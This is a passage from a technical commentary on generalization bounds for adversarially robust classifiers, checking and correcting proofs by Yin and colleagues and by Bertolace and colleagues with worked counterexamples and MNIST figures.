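The formula also gives the exact minimum over the ball, which the first term of the robust bound requires. For a linear classifier, k − 1 leads and ℓ1 norms determine this minimum for each example, so there is no need to run an attack. The formula allows pixels to leave their valid range, for example by becoming darker than black. An adversary restricted to that range cannot do more damage, so the bound still holds.

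The margin the attack removes depends on how the weights are spread over the pixels. Suppose that w_y − w_j has Euclidean length 1 and d = 784. If all its weight is on one pixel, its ℓ1 norm is 1, and an attack with ε = 0.1 removes 0.1 from the margin. If the weight is spread equally over all pixels, its ℓ1 norm is √784 = 28, and the same attack removes 2.8.

### The complexity for two classes

Let F contain the functions x ↦ w·x with ‖w‖_p ≤ W, where ‖w‖_p = (Σ|w_i|^p)^(1/p). This extends the Euclidean limit Λ of the previous section to any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. Let F_ε contain the lowest margins y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁ for the same vectors w, and define q by 1/p + 1/q = 1, so that q = 2 for p = 2 and q = ∞ for p = 1. Yin and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that

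max{ Rad(F), c·εW·d^(1/q)/√n } ≤ Rad(F_ε) ≤ Rad(F) + εW·d^(1/q)/√n,

where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The cleanest proof comes from Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*. Write u = Σ σᵢyᵢxᵢ and s = Σ σᵢ. Then

Rad(F_ε) = (1/n) × the average over the signs of [ max over w of (w·u − εs‖w‖₁) ].

The upper bound uses the fact that the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima. The first part, the maximum of w·u, contributes exactly Rad(F), because the products σᵢyᵢ are again independent random signs. The second part is the maximum of −εs‖w‖₁. If s is positive, this maximum is 0, reached at w = 0. If s is negative, it is reached at the w with the largest ℓ1 norm. Under the limit ‖w‖_p ≤ W, that vector has d equal entries of size W/d^(1/p), so its ℓ1 norm is W·d^(1−1/p) = W·d^(1/q). Since s is as often negative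 as positive, the second part averages half of εW·d^(1/q) times the average of |s|. That average is at most √n, so after division by n the second part is at most εW·d^(1/q)/(2√n), half the corresponding term in Yin and colleagues' bound.

**Lower bound.** Reversing all the signs σᵢ turns u into −u and s into −s without changing the average. Replacing w by −w changes the sign of w·u but not ‖w‖₁. The complexity is therefore also the average of the maximum of w·u + εs‖w‖₁, and of the maximum of −w·u + εs‖w‖₁. Since the sum of two maxima is at least the maximum of the sum, taking the mean of two such expressions gives a lower bound on the complexity. If the terms with εs‖w‖₁ cancel, the bound is Rad(F). If the terms with w·u cancel, the bound is the perturbation part, which is εW·d^(1/q)/(2n) times the average of |s|. By Khinchine's inequality that average is at least √(n/2), which gives c =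 1/(2√2), about 0.35.

Both bounds contain the same perturbation part, which is about 0.40·εW·d^(1/q)/√n for large n, because the average of |s| is then about 0.80√n. The complexity is at least the larger of the natural part and the perturbation part, and at most their sum, so the bounds determine it to within a factor of 2.

The original proof of the lower bound has a gap. Yin and colleagues observe that the best w has the same signs as u, replace ‖w‖₁ by the sum of the products of wᵢ with the sign of uᵢ, and then maximize over all w. If some entry of u is smaller than εs in absolute value, the w that attains the new maximum has the opposite sign in that entry, so the substitution is invalid. For a single one-pixel example with x = 0.1, y = 1, ε = 0.5 and W = 1, their formula gives a complexity of 0.5, but the true value is 0.3. The formula never underestimates the complexity, so their upper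 bound still holds, and the argument of Awasthi and colleagues proves the lower bound.

### Where the dimension comes from

The factor d^(1/q) appears because the adversary's damage is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Any limit on the ℓp norm with p > 1 lets the weights spread across pixels, so their ℓ1 norm can grow with the number of pixels d. At d = 784, the factor is 784 for p = ∞, 28 for p = 2 and 1 for p = 1. A limit on the ℓ1 norm controls the damage directly, so at p = 1 the perturbation term remains, as εW/√n, but does not depend on d.

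For p = 2, if every input has Euclidean length at most r, the upper bound in Theorem 2 is at most W(r + ε√d)/√n. The largest perturbation has Euclidean length ε√d, so the adversary has the same effect on this bound as lengthening every input by that amount.

Awasthi and colleagues show that the dimension factor comes from a mismatch between the norm that limits the attack and the norm that limits the weights. For an attack limited to ε in the ℓr norm and weights limited in the ℓp norm, they replace d^(1/q) with max(1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p)), which equals 1 whenever 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1. A Euclidean limit on the weights is therefore enough against an ℓ2 attack, but only p = 1 meets the condition against an ℓ∞ attack. They recommend penalizing the weights in the dual of the attack's norm, which measures how much the attack can change a linear score. This is the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ attack and the ℓ2 norm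 for an ℓ2 attack.

Comparing p = 1 with p = 2 at the same W overstates the advantage of the ℓ1 limit, because the two limits allow different classifiers. The weight vector with 784 equal entries and Euclidean length 1 needs W = 1 under an ℓ2 limit and W = 28 under an ℓ1 limit, and the perturbation term is then 28ε/√n in both cases. An ℓ1 limit helps only if a classifier with weight on relatively few pixels is accurate enough.

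It also leaves the natural part somewhat dependent on d. For p = 1 and pixel values between −1 and 1, Awasthi and colleagues quote the standard bound Rad(F) ≤ W√(2 log(2d)/n). This bound grows slowly with d, rising by about 9% when the number of pixels quadruples from 784 to 3,136.

### What the lower bound implies for test error

Theorem 2's lower bound applies to the complexity of the worst-case margins, whereas the robust bound uses the complexity of the worst-case losses. Contraction shows only that the complexity of the losses is at most 1/γ times that of the margins, so the theorem does not prove that robust learning needs more data in higher dimension.

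The complexity of the worst-case ramp losses can be much smaller than that of the margins. Suppose all pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and ε = 1. The adversary can turn any image black, which makes every linear score zero, so M_ε ≤ 0 for every w and every example. Every worst-case ramp loss is then 1, so the complexity of these losses is 0. But the lower bound on the complexity of the margins does not shrink, and it keeps growing as ε increases beyond 1.

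Even a lower bound for the losses would concern the worst classifier in the class, not necessarily the one that training selects.

*On Robust Multiclass Learnability* (Xu and Liu, 2022) uses the Natarajan dimension to study linear classifiers without any norm limit. This dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which one can assign two different labels each so that the class realizes every combination of choices between them. For linear classifiers it lies between (d − 1)(k − 1) and a constant times dk·log(dk). Xu and Liu show that the same bounds hold for the adversarial version of the dimension under attacks with an ℓp limit, and for a related quantity that gives an upper bound on the number of examples required. By this measure, the number of examples that suffices for every distribution is of much the same order with and without an adversary.

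This is consistent with Theorem 2. The Natarajan dimension already grows with d on clean inputs, so the adversary adds little to it. The norm-based natural complexity can be independent of d, so the increase caused by the adversary can be noticeable.

For some distributions, robust classification does require more examples. Yin and colleagues cite a result by Schmidt and colleagues on two well-separated spherical Gaussian distributions in d dimensions. A constant number of examples is enough to tell them apart on clean inputs, but robust classification requires on the order of √d examples. This result concerns the learned classifier's error on one family of distributions, so it supports the claim about test error, which a lower bound on complexity cannot do.

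### From two classes to k

For k classes, Yin and colleagues limit each class vector separately, with ‖w_j‖_p ≤ W. Their Theorem 4 says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such classifier has robust risk at most

(share of the sample with M_ε ≤ γ) + (2Wk/γ)·[ ε√k·d^(1/q)/√n + (1/n) Σ_y A_y ] + 3√( log(2/δ) / (2n) ),

where A_y is the average over the signs of ‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖_q, with the sum running only over the examples of class y.

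The proof starts by writing the worst-case loss as a maximum of k functions. For each class j, define

g_j(x, y) = (w_y − w_j)·x − ε‖w_y − w_j‖₁ + γ·1(y = j).

For j = y the first two parts are zero, so g_y = γ. For the other classes, g_j is the worst-case lead over rival j. The smallest of the k values is therefore M_ε capped at γ. As in the natural proof, the cap leaves the ramp loss unchanged. The smallest value has the largest loss, so

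φ(M_ε(x, y)) = max over j of φ(g_j(x, y)).

The lemma on maxima bounds the complexity of this maximum by the sum of k complexities, and contraction removes the ramp from each, introducing a factor of 1/γ.

It remains to bound the complexity of a single g_j. The true class y changes from example to example, so the proof groups the examples by label. Write u_y for the sum of σᵢxᵢ over the n_y examples of class y, and s_y for the sum of their signs. The offset γ again contributes nothing, which leaves

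(1/n) × the average of [ max over the weights of Σ over y ≠ j of ( (w_y − w_j)·u_y − εs_y‖w_y − w_j‖₁ ) ].

The proof now lets every label y choose its own difference vector, although all of them share w_j. This can only raise the maximum. Each difference has ℓp norm at most 2W, so every label poses a two-class problem with the limit 2W and n_y examples. By the two-class argument, it contributes at most 2W(A_y + ε·d^(1/q)·√n_y). Summing over y, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Σ√n_y ≤ √(kn). Summing over j multiplies everything by at most k. The complexity of the worst-case losses is therefore at most

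(2Wk/γ)·[ ε√k·d^(1/q)/√n + (1/n) Σ_y A_y ].

The k^(3/2) combines a factor of k from the lemma on maxima, which adds up k functions, with a factor of √k from splitting the sample into k groups.

### A missing factor of 2 and a missing limit

The last expression bounds the complexity. The robust risk bound, Corollary 3 of Yin and colleagues, contains twice this complexity, so the factor in Theorem 4 should be 4Wk/γ rather than the printed 2Wk/γ.

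The sharper two-class constant resolves this for the perturbation term only. With it, the perturbation part for each label is at most half of what the proof allows, so doubling it gives the printed value, and the term 2εWk^(3/2)·d^(1/q)/(γ√n) is correct as it stands. The clean term still needs the factor 4.

A second defect is that Theorem 4 may not reduce to the natural bound at ε = 0. For p = 2, the natural bound's complexity term is 4kWr/(γ√n), but the clean term of Theorem 4, with its corrected factor, can be as large as 4k^(3/2)·Wr/(γ√n), because the lengths A_y can sum to r√(kn) when the classes are of equal size. This is √k times the natural term, or about 3.2 times for ten classes and 10 times for a hundred.

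We can remove this defect by taking the true-class score out of the maximum, as in the proof of the natural bound:

min(M_ε(x, y), γ) = w_y·x − max over j of [ w_j·x + ε‖w_y − w_j‖₁ − γ·1(y = j) ].

The score w_y·x now appears once rather than k times. Its complexity is at most k·Rad(Π₁(H)), and the clean scores inside the maximum contribute another k·Rad(Π₁(H)). Only the ℓ1 norms still require a split by label. After multiplication by 2/γ, the complexity terms are

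(4k/γ)·Rad(Π₁(H)) + 2εWk^(3/2)·d^(1/q)/(γ√n).

The first term is the natural term, and the second is the perturbation term as printed in Theorem 4. At ε = 0, the bound now reduces to the natural bound. The factor k^(3/2) remains, but only in the perturbation term.

### The size of the terms

The table uses the values for the MNIST handwritten digits, d = 784 pixels per image and n = 60,000 training images, with ε = 0.1 and W = γ = 1. It gives the perturbation term as printed and at twice that size. The doubled value is the one the original proof supports without the sharper constant.

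| Classes | Norm limit on each class vector | Perturbation term as printed | Twice the printed term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | p = 1 | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| 10 | p = 2 | 0.72 | 1.45 |
| 100 | p = 1 | 0.82 | 1.63 |
| 100 | p = 2 | 22.9 | 45.7 |

When p = 2, this term alone makes the bound vacuous for ten classes with the looser constant but not with the sharper one, and for a hundred classes with either. The term grows like k^(3/2)/√n, so ten times as many classes require a thousand times as many examples to keep it the same size. Reducing the p = 2 term to 0.1 takes about 3.1 million examples for ten classes and 3.1 billion for a hundred.

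The other terms are larger than 0.026. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the quoted bound for p = 1 gives a single-class complexity of at most 0.0157, so the natural term for ten classes is up to 40 × 0.0157 = 0.63. Under the original split by label, with the corrected factor 4, the same estimate gives 1.98, which makes the bound vacuous. For p = 2, an image with 100 white pixels on a black background has Euclidean length 10. A sample of such images gives a natural term of up to 1.63, so the bound is vacuous even on clean inputs.

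Setting γ = 1 is also much more demanding for p = 1. If ‖w_j‖₁ ≤ 1, every score lies between −1 and 1, so no margin can exceed 2. A trained classifier may well have typical worst-case margins of 0.1. Keeping γ = 1 would then count nearly every training example as having too little margin, but lowering γ to 0.1 multiplies both complexity terms by ten.

Later work changed the dependence on k. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, replace the ball around each input by a finite grid of perturbations, fine enough that the loss hardly changes between neighbouring points. They treat every grid point as an additional input and then use covering numbers. For linear classifiers with the joint limit Σ‖w_j‖₂² ≤ Λ², their complexity term is of order

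(Λ(r + ε√d)/(γ√n)) · √( log k + d·(logarithmic factors) ) · log n.

The bound depends on the number of classes only through its logarithm, but it has a second factor of √d because the number of grid points is exponential in d. Mustafa and colleagues attribute this factor to the size of the perturbation set and note that it shrinks if the perturbations lie in a lower-dimensional space.

At d = 784 the extra factor is 28 before constants and logarithms, while k^(3/2) is 32 for ten classes and about 31,600 for a thousand. The newer bound therefore helps little with ten digits but greatly with a thousand classes, provided that the joint limit Λ doesn't grow much with k. Xiao and colleagues also avoid a separate factor of k by covering the multi-class loss directly instead of one class at a time. Both results suggest that the factor k^(3/2) comes from the method of proof.

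### Experiments on handwritten digits

Yin and colleagues used MNIST to test two of their predictions, that an ℓ1 penalty narrows the robust generalization gap and that more pixels widen it. They trained ten-class linear classifiers on the worst-case cross-entropy loss, a standard smooth loss, plus λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Each run used only 1,000 randomly chosen training images, to make the gap large enough to see. Training alternated between computing altered images from the closed form and updating the weights by stochastic gradient descent.

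With ten classes, the closed form gives the input with the lowest margin. This input may not have the highest cross-entropy, which depends on all nine incorrect classes, so the training loss was not always the true worst case. The closed form is still an exact test of whether an attack can cause an error, and the gap in accuracy depends only on whether it can.

The first experiment varied ε and λ, with 10 runs for each pair. Yin and colleagues' 2019 conference slides show results for λ = 0, 0.001 and 0.002 and ε up to 0.03, with gaps of roughly 5 to 35 percentage points between robust training and test accuracy. The gap shrank as λ grew. This agrees with the theory, although a smaller gap can come from lower training accuracy as well as from higher test accuracy. For example, a penalty strong enough to set all weights to zero would eliminate the gap but make the classifier useless.

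The second experiment used no penalty and compared three image sizes: 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels. Shrinking an image replaced each 2-by-2 block of pixels with one pixel whose value was the square root of the sum of their squares. Enlarging it replaced each pixel of value a with four of value a/2. Both operations preserve the image's Euclidean length. The gap grew with the number of pixels, for ε up to 0.015. The theory for p = 2 predicts that the perturbation term doubles at each step, since √d is 14, 28 and 56.

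The enlargement adds no information, so its effect can be calculated exactly. A linear classifier on the enlarged image gets the same clean score as before if each of the four copies has half the original weight. The ℓ1 norm of the weights then doubles, and no other division of the weight among the copies makes it smaller. An attack of size ε on 3,136 pixels therefore has the same effect as an attack of size 2ε on the original 784. The step from 784 to 3,136 pixels confirms that ε√d is the relevant quantity, but it provides little evidence about images whose extra pixels add real detail. The step down to 196 pixels discards detail, so it changes the learning problem as well as the dimension.

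Neither experiment varied the number of classes, so neither tested the factor k^(3/2).

More recent theory covers the test error of the trained classifier directly, at least for two classes. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) assume Gaussian inputs and labels that follow a linear rule, possibly with noise, and let n and d grow in a fixed ratio. They derive exact formulas for the natural and boundary risks of the classifier that penalized adversarial training selects. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the boundary risk depends on ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, the ratio of how far the attack can shift the score w·x to the score's typical size. They also find that penalizing the dual norm of the attack can substantially improve both robustness and accuracy, and that the choice of penalty matters more as ε grows when data are scarce. These results support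 using ℓ1 penalties against ℓ∞ attacks more strongly than the gaps on MNIST do, though only under the Gaussian assumption.

Setting λ = 0 does not remove regularization either. Vilucchio and colleagues cite earlier results that gradient descent without a penalty acts like training with a Euclidean penalty, which is the case p = 2 with its factor of √d. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) shows for linear models that this implicit bias can significantly affect robustness and can come from the optimization algorithm or the architecture.

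## Lipschitz scores and a shifted hinge loss

The worst input in the ball has a closed form for linear scores, but not for most other classifiers. Bertolace and colleagues avoid searching for it by bounding how far the scores can move within the ball. They compare that bound with the clean margin, which lets them bound the robust risk by a loss on clean examples alone. For two classes, the argument works once we repair a few steps. For k classes, the theorem fails as stated, and the loss must allow for twice the movement.

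The counterexamples and repairs that follow come from an independent check of the paper's proofs. The March 2024 preprint, held in the University of Southampton's repository, contains the same statements as the paper. In *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization* (2025), Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos study the attacker's problem of spreading a limited budget over many inputs.

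### From input changes to score changes

Take two classes and a single score function h. It is Lipschitz with constant B if

|h(x') − h(x)| ≤ B‖x' − x‖ for all inputs x and x'.

If the score has Lipschitz constant B, an adversary who moves the input by at most ε changes the score by at most ζ = Bε. For a linear score w·x under an ℓ∞ attack, B is ‖w‖₁, and some change of size ε moves the score by exactly ζ. A nonlinear score may be steep in one region and nearly flat elsewhere, so for most inputs it may move by much less than ζ.

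If the margin y·h(x) is greater than ζ, it stays positive throughout the ball and the input is safe. The shifted hinge loss turns this condition into a surrogate:

φ₂(t) = max(0, 2 − t/ζ).

The shifted hinge reaches 1 when the margin t falls to ζ, where the classifier is still correct. The unshifted hinge, φ₁(t) = max(0, 1 − t/ζ), reaches 1 only at margin zero. The last row of the table gives the shifted hinge clipped at 1, which the proof uses.

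| Margin | −ζ | 0 | 0.5ζ | ζ | 1.5ζ | 2ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted hinge φ₁ | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted hinge φ₂ | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shifted hinge, clipped at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

For example, if B = 3 and ε = 0.1, then ζ is 0.3. A correct answer with margin 0.2 has a shifted hinge loss of 1.33, because the adversary may be able to overturn it. An answer with margin 0.4 is safe but still has a loss of 0.67, and the loss reaches zero at a margin of 0.6.

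If some x' in the ball has y·h(x') ≤ 0, then y·h(x) ≤ ζ and φ₂ is at least 1. The robust risk is therefore at most the expected value of φ₂ on clean inputs. Evaluating φ₂ uses the score on each clean input and the constant B, so it doesn't require computing an attack.

Bertolace and colleagues state their theorem for a stronger adversary, who can choose any x' whose score differs from h(x) by at most ζ, however far x' is from x. These inputs include the whole ball around x, so the theorem also covers the original adversary. If h is zero at some input, the stronger adversary succeeds exactly when the clean margin is at most ζ, so the robust risk in the theorem is the probability that the clean margin is this small.

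The paper also bounds the robust risk below by the expected value of φ₁ and above by that of φ₂. The lower bound is wrong, because φ₁ grows without limit as the margin becomes more negative. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 10% of inputs, with margin −9ζ, and right on the others, with margin 2ζ. Its robust risk is 0.1, but φ₁ is 10 at every wrong input, so its expected value is 1. The lower bound would still fail if φ₁ were clipped at 1. If every label is +1 and h is ζ/2 everywhere, no perturbation causes an error, but φ₁ is 0.5 at every input. The theorem uses only the upper bound, so this mistake does not affect it.

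### The theorem for two classes

Fix ζ before drawing the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class H has robust risk at most

(1/n) Σ φ₂(yᵢh(xᵢ)) + (2/ζ) Rad(H) + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where Rad(H) is the expected Rademacher complexity. The proof follows that of the natural bound, with the slope 1/ζ of φ₂ in place of the ramp's 1/γ. The labels yᵢ again disappear into the random signs.

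The uniform bound requires losses between 0 and 1, but φ₂ is 2 at margin zero and has no upper limit. Replacing one example can then change the sample average by much more than 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality no longer gives the stated confidence term.

Clipping the loss at 1 fixes the proof. The clipped loss min(1, φ₂) lies between 0 and 1, has the same Lipschitz constant 1/ζ, and still equals 1 whenever the margin is at most ζ. The bound therefore holds with the clipped loss in the first term. It also holds as printed, because φ₂ is never smaller than its clipped version. The clipped loss gives a tighter bound, since a training example with margin −9ζ adds 1/n to the average clipped loss but 11/n to the average of φ₂. The clipped loss is not convex, however, so it makes sense to train with φ₂ and compute the bound with the clipped loss.

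The clipped loss is the ramp loss with margin level γ = ζ, shifted to the right by ζ. The theorem is therefore the ordinary margin bound with a stricter threshold, which is why it uses the natural Rademacher complexity.

Bertolace and colleagues describe the same trade-off in ζ as the ramp loss has in γ. A larger value shrinks the complexity term but loosens the surrogate. As ζ approaches zero, the complexity term grows without limit, even though the adversary can then barely change the scores. This happens only because the ramp's width equals the score change. We can separate the width from the score change by letting the loss fall from 1 at margin ζ to 0 at margin ζ + γ. The complexity term becomes (2/γ) Rad(H), and at ζ = 0 the bound reduces to the natural one for any chosen γ.

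### One guarantee for a range of attack strengths

The theorem covers a single ζ chosen in advance. A user may want to know after training how the classifier would fare against weaker and stronger attacks, so Bertolace and colleagues extend the theorem to all ζ up to a limit r. Their proof uses the grid argument that frees the choice of γ in the natural bound, here with the values r/τ, r/τ², r/τ³ and so on for a ratio τ > 1 (they write γ for this ratio). With probability at least 1 − δ, for all ζ in (0, r] and all h in H, the robust risk at ζ is at most

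(1/n) Σ φ₂(yᵢh(xᵢ)) + (2τ/ζ) Rad(H) + √( log log_τ(τr/ζ) / n ) + √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The confidence term for the j-th grid value includes an extra √(log j / n), which keeps the total failure probability at most δ. For a given ζ, the proof uses the nearest grid value below it, which is at least ζ/τ.

This step is safe for the natural risk, which does not depend on the margin level. The robust risk does depend on ζ, so a guarantee at the smaller grid value covers only a weaker adversary. For example, if r = 1, τ = 2 and ζ = 0.9, the smaller grid value is 0.5. If all margins are 0.7, an adversary that can change scores by at most 0.5 never succeeds, but one that can change them by up to 0.9 may always succeed.

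We can close the gap by treating all ζ in one grid interval together. The clipped loss depends only on the ratio of the margin to ζ, and its slope in that ratio is at most 1. Let the combined class contain all functions y·h(x)/ζ with h in H and ζ in the interval. For given random signs, the best correlation at a fixed ζ is that of H divided by ζ. If H contains the zero function, the best correlation is never negative, so it is largest at the lower end of the interval. The complexity of the combined class is therefore at most (τ/ζ) Rad(H) for every ζ in the interval, and the rest of the proof still holds. The printed theorem is then true for every class that contains the zero function, including linear and kernel classifiers with a norm limit.

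*Risk Analysis and Design* (2025) offers another way to check several attack strengths. It studies deployment-time attacks on support vector regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, and uses a notion of complexity to evaluate their risk. The user can test several choices for the adversary's actions, and the results extend to a wider family of relaxed optimization methods.

### Twice the movement for k classes

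For k classes, the printed theorem replaces y·h(x) with the margin M(x, y) and multiplies the complexity term by k, which gives (2k/ζ) Rad(H) for a fixed ζ. The margin can also fall by 2ζ when each score can move by ζ, which is a second difference from the binary result, although Bertolace and colleagues describe the factor of k as the only one.

With the earlier scores 2.0, 1.4 and −0.3 and ζ = 0.4, the adversary can cause an error, but the margin of 0.6 gives a shifted hinge loss of only 2 − 0.6/0.4 = 0.5. A surrogate loss must be at least 1 wherever the adversary can cause an error. The binary theorem avoids this problem because y·h(x) is the difference between the scores h(x)/2 and −h(x)/2, each of which can move by only ζ/2.

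The proof fails, and the theorem is also false. Suppose the input is a single number x and the two classes have scores x and −x. Both scores have Lipschitz constant 1, so ζ = ε. Suppose also that every example has x = 0.9ζ and belongs to class 1. The margin is 1.8ζ and the loss is 0.2, but the adversary can move x to −0.1ζ, so the robust risk is 1. If H contains only this classifier, the complexity term is at most 3.6/√n. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the printed bound is about 0.25, which is below the robust risk.

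The paper doesn't specify which norm it uses to measure the change in the scores. If it is the Euclidean norm over the whole score vector, the margin can fall by √2·ζ, which is still more than the loss allows for.

Replacing ζ by 2ζ inside the loss corrects the theorem. For the three scores, the new loss is 2 − 0.6/0.8 = 1.25, which is above 1 as it should be. With clipping, and for ζ fixed in advance, the robust risk is at most

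(1/n) Σ min(1, max(0, 2 − M(xᵢ, yᵢ)/(2ζ))) + (2k/ζ) Rad(Π₁(H)) + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The corrected loss is 0 when the margin is at least 4ζ, so capping the margin at 4ζ doesn't change the loss. The capped margin has complexity at most 2k Rad(Π₁(H)), by the argument used for the natural bound. Contraction adds a factor of 1/(2ζ) and the uniform bound adds a factor of 2, so the coefficient is 2k/ζ.

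The coefficient 2k/ζ is the same as in the paper, but for a different reason. The standard factor is 4k divided by the ramp's width. Bertolace and colleagues use a ramp of width ζ and bound the complexity of the margins by k single-class complexities, half the usual number, without a valid argument for the halving when k exceeds 2. In the corrected theorem the ramp is 2ζ wide, so the standard factor is 4k/(2ζ) = 2k/ζ, and only the sample loss has to change.

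The Rademacher complexity must also be that of the single-class score set Π₁(H). The paper defines Rad(H) for functions of the pair (x, y), so on a labelled sample it involves only the true-class scores. The proof splits the margin into the true-class score and the highest rival score, then drops the rival scores and multiplies by k.

That step can leave out all the complexity of the hypothesis class. Suppose there are two classes, every example belongs to class 1, and every classifier gives class 1 the score 0. Suppose also that the classifiers can produce any pattern of +1 and −1 scores for class 2 on any sample. The true-class scores never vary, so Rad(H) on the labelled sample is 0. But one classifier gives class 2 the score −1 on the training inputs and +1 on all others. If ζ is at most 0.5, this classifier has zero training loss under the printed formula, yet it errs on almost every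 new input when inputs have a continuous distribution. Using Π₁(H) instead makes the complexity 1, so the bound no longer falsely guarantees a low error.

The complexity term in Bertolace and colleagues' bound grows linearly in the number of classes k, and keeping it constant typically requires a sample size that grows like k², as in the natural bound. They conclude instead that the required sample size grows linearly in k.

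### A missing logarithm for pixel attacks

To evaluate the binary bound for affine scores a·x + b, Bertolace and colleagues first replace Rad(H) by a bound based on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of two-valued classifiers can label in every possible way. This bound applies to the predicted signs and ignores the size of the scores. Real-valued affine scores with an unrestricted intercept b have infinite Rademacher complexity, because whenever the random signs do not sum to zero, b can be chosen to make the scores' correlation with them arbitrarily large. The real-valued theorem therefore needs a limit on the weights.

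Their next result imposes one. It appends a constant 1 to the input, writing x̄ = (x, 1) and w = (a, b), and assumes that ‖x̄‖ ≤ u and that w has dual norm at most v. The result then states that

Rad(H) ≤ uv/√n.

This holds for Euclidean norms, where it is the earlier bound for linear classifiers. The proof requires a norm that comes from an inner product, which the ℓ∞ norm does not, so it does not apply to pixel attacks with an ℓ1 limit on the weights.

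Two one-pixel images give a counterexample. Let their pixel values be 1 and −1, so that the extended inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, 1). For every choice of signs, one coordinate of Σ σᵢx̄ᵢ is ±2 and the other is 0. The largest absolute coordinate is always 2, so the complexity is exactly v, which exceeds the stated limit of v/√2 (about 0.71v) for u = 1.

The discrepancy grows with the number of pixels. If all pixels are independent random signs, each coordinate of Σ σᵢx̄ᵢ has typical size √n. The largest of d such coordinates is about √(2n log d) when n is much larger than log d. The complexity is then about v√(2 log d / n), so a factor of order √(log d) is unavoidable. The standard bound for p = 1 from the previous section contains this factor. With the appended constant counted as one more coordinate, it becomes

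Rad(H) ≤ uv √( 2 log(2(d + 1)) / n ).

For 784 pixels, the correction multiplies the complexity by about 3.8. The table shows how this changes the term (2/ζ) Rad(H) for distinguishing the digits 0 and 1, using 12,665 training images and u = v = 1, so that ζ = ε.

| ε | Complexity term as printed | With the missing factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 1.36 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
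| 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

At ε = 0.05, the correction alone makes the bound vacuous. The term is largest for the smallest attack because the ramp's width shrinks with ζ. The paper claims that the sample size for linear classifiers depends only on the desired accuracy and confidence, but the ℓ∞ case needs an additional factor of log d.

### Training as a linear program

Because φ₂ is convex and piecewise linear, a standard solver can find a linear classifier with the lowest average loss. Bertolace and colleagues introduce a variable tᵢ for the loss on each example and a variable lⱼ for the absolute value of each weight. They minimize (1/n) Σ tᵢ subject to

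- tᵢ ≥ 2 − yᵢ(w·x̄ᵢ)/ε and tᵢ ≥ 0 for every example;
- lⱼ ≥ wⱼ and lⱼ ≥ −wⱼ for every weight;
- Σ lⱼ ≤ 1.

The first constraints keep tᵢ at or above the shifted hinge loss, and the minimization makes it equal to that loss. The other constraints limit ‖w‖₁ to at most 1, so an attack of size ε changes the score by at most ε. Without this limit, scaling up all the weights could reduce the loss without making the classifier more robust. The program has n + 2(d + 1) variables, or 14,235 for the digits 0 and 1.

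No attack appears in the program, and Bertolace and colleagues count this as a saving over adversarial training. For linear classifiers, however, the two methods nearly coincide. The exact worst-case margin is y(w·x̄) − ε‖a‖₁, since the adversary cannot change the appended constant. Inserting it into the unshifted hinge gives

max(0, 1 + ‖a‖₁ − y(w·x̄)/ε).

When the pixel weights use the whole norm limit, ‖a‖₁ = 1 and the worst-case loss equals the shifted hinge loss. The linear program then performs adversarial training with the inner maximization already solved. If ‖a‖₁ is smaller, the shifted hinge loss can overestimate the worst-case loss. Replacing the 2 in the first constraint with 1 plus the sum of the lⱼ for the pixel weights gives the exact worst-case loss, and the problem remains a linear program.

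Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* that adversarial training of linear models is a convex problem more generally. They note that generic convex solvers can be inefficient on large problems and propose algorithms tailored to this one. The Lipschitz argument should therefore be useful mainly for nonlinear scores, for which the inner maximization has no simple solution.

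The paper derives its guarantee for the linear program with inputs, weights and attack radius limited to 1. Every score then lies between −1 and 1, so the loss 2 − y(w·x̄) is never below 1 and the bound is vacuous for any sample. The printed guarantee adds another 1 for the complexity term, so it is always above 2.

The additional 1 is avoidable, since it comes from choosing the grid ratio τ = √n/2, which makes the printed complexity term 2τ/√n equal to 1 at every sample size. Because ζ = r here, the term with the double logarithm is zero for every τ. A ratio close to 1 would reduce the complexity term to about 2/√n. For the digits 0 and 1, that is 0.018, or 0.068 with the missing logarithm included, but the loss would still be at least 1.

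Part of the difficulty is that an adversary with ε = 1 is too strong. If pixel values lie between −1 and 1, the worst-case margin y(a·x + b) − ‖a‖₁ is at most yb. The adversary can therefore defeat the classifier on every input whose label disagrees with the sign of b, so no affine classifier has a lower robust risk than one that always predicts the more common class.

At this setting, the loss never reaches its flat part, where it is zero, so its average is 2 minus the inner product of w with the average of yᵢx̄ᵢ. Under an ℓ1 limit, the program can minimize the average loss by placing all the weight on the coordinate where the average of yᵢx̄ᵢ is largest in absolute value. The resulting classifier uses only one pixel or ignores the image altogether. The same happens whenever ε is at least 0.5, because no margin can then exceed 2ε.

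For kernel classifiers, Bertolace and colleagues replace the ℓ1 limit with a Euclidean limit v in the transformed space. Training becomes a second-order cone program, which allows constraints on Euclidean lengths as well as linear ones. With all limits and ζ set to 1, the loss again never falls below 1.

The kernel bound takes ζ as given, so we still have to relate it to the attack radius. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x'‖₂²/(2s²)), moving an input by ε moves its feature vector by at most ε/s, so the score changes by at most vε/s. A wider kernel lowers this limit but makes nearby inputs harder to separate.

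### Experiments on four pairs of classes

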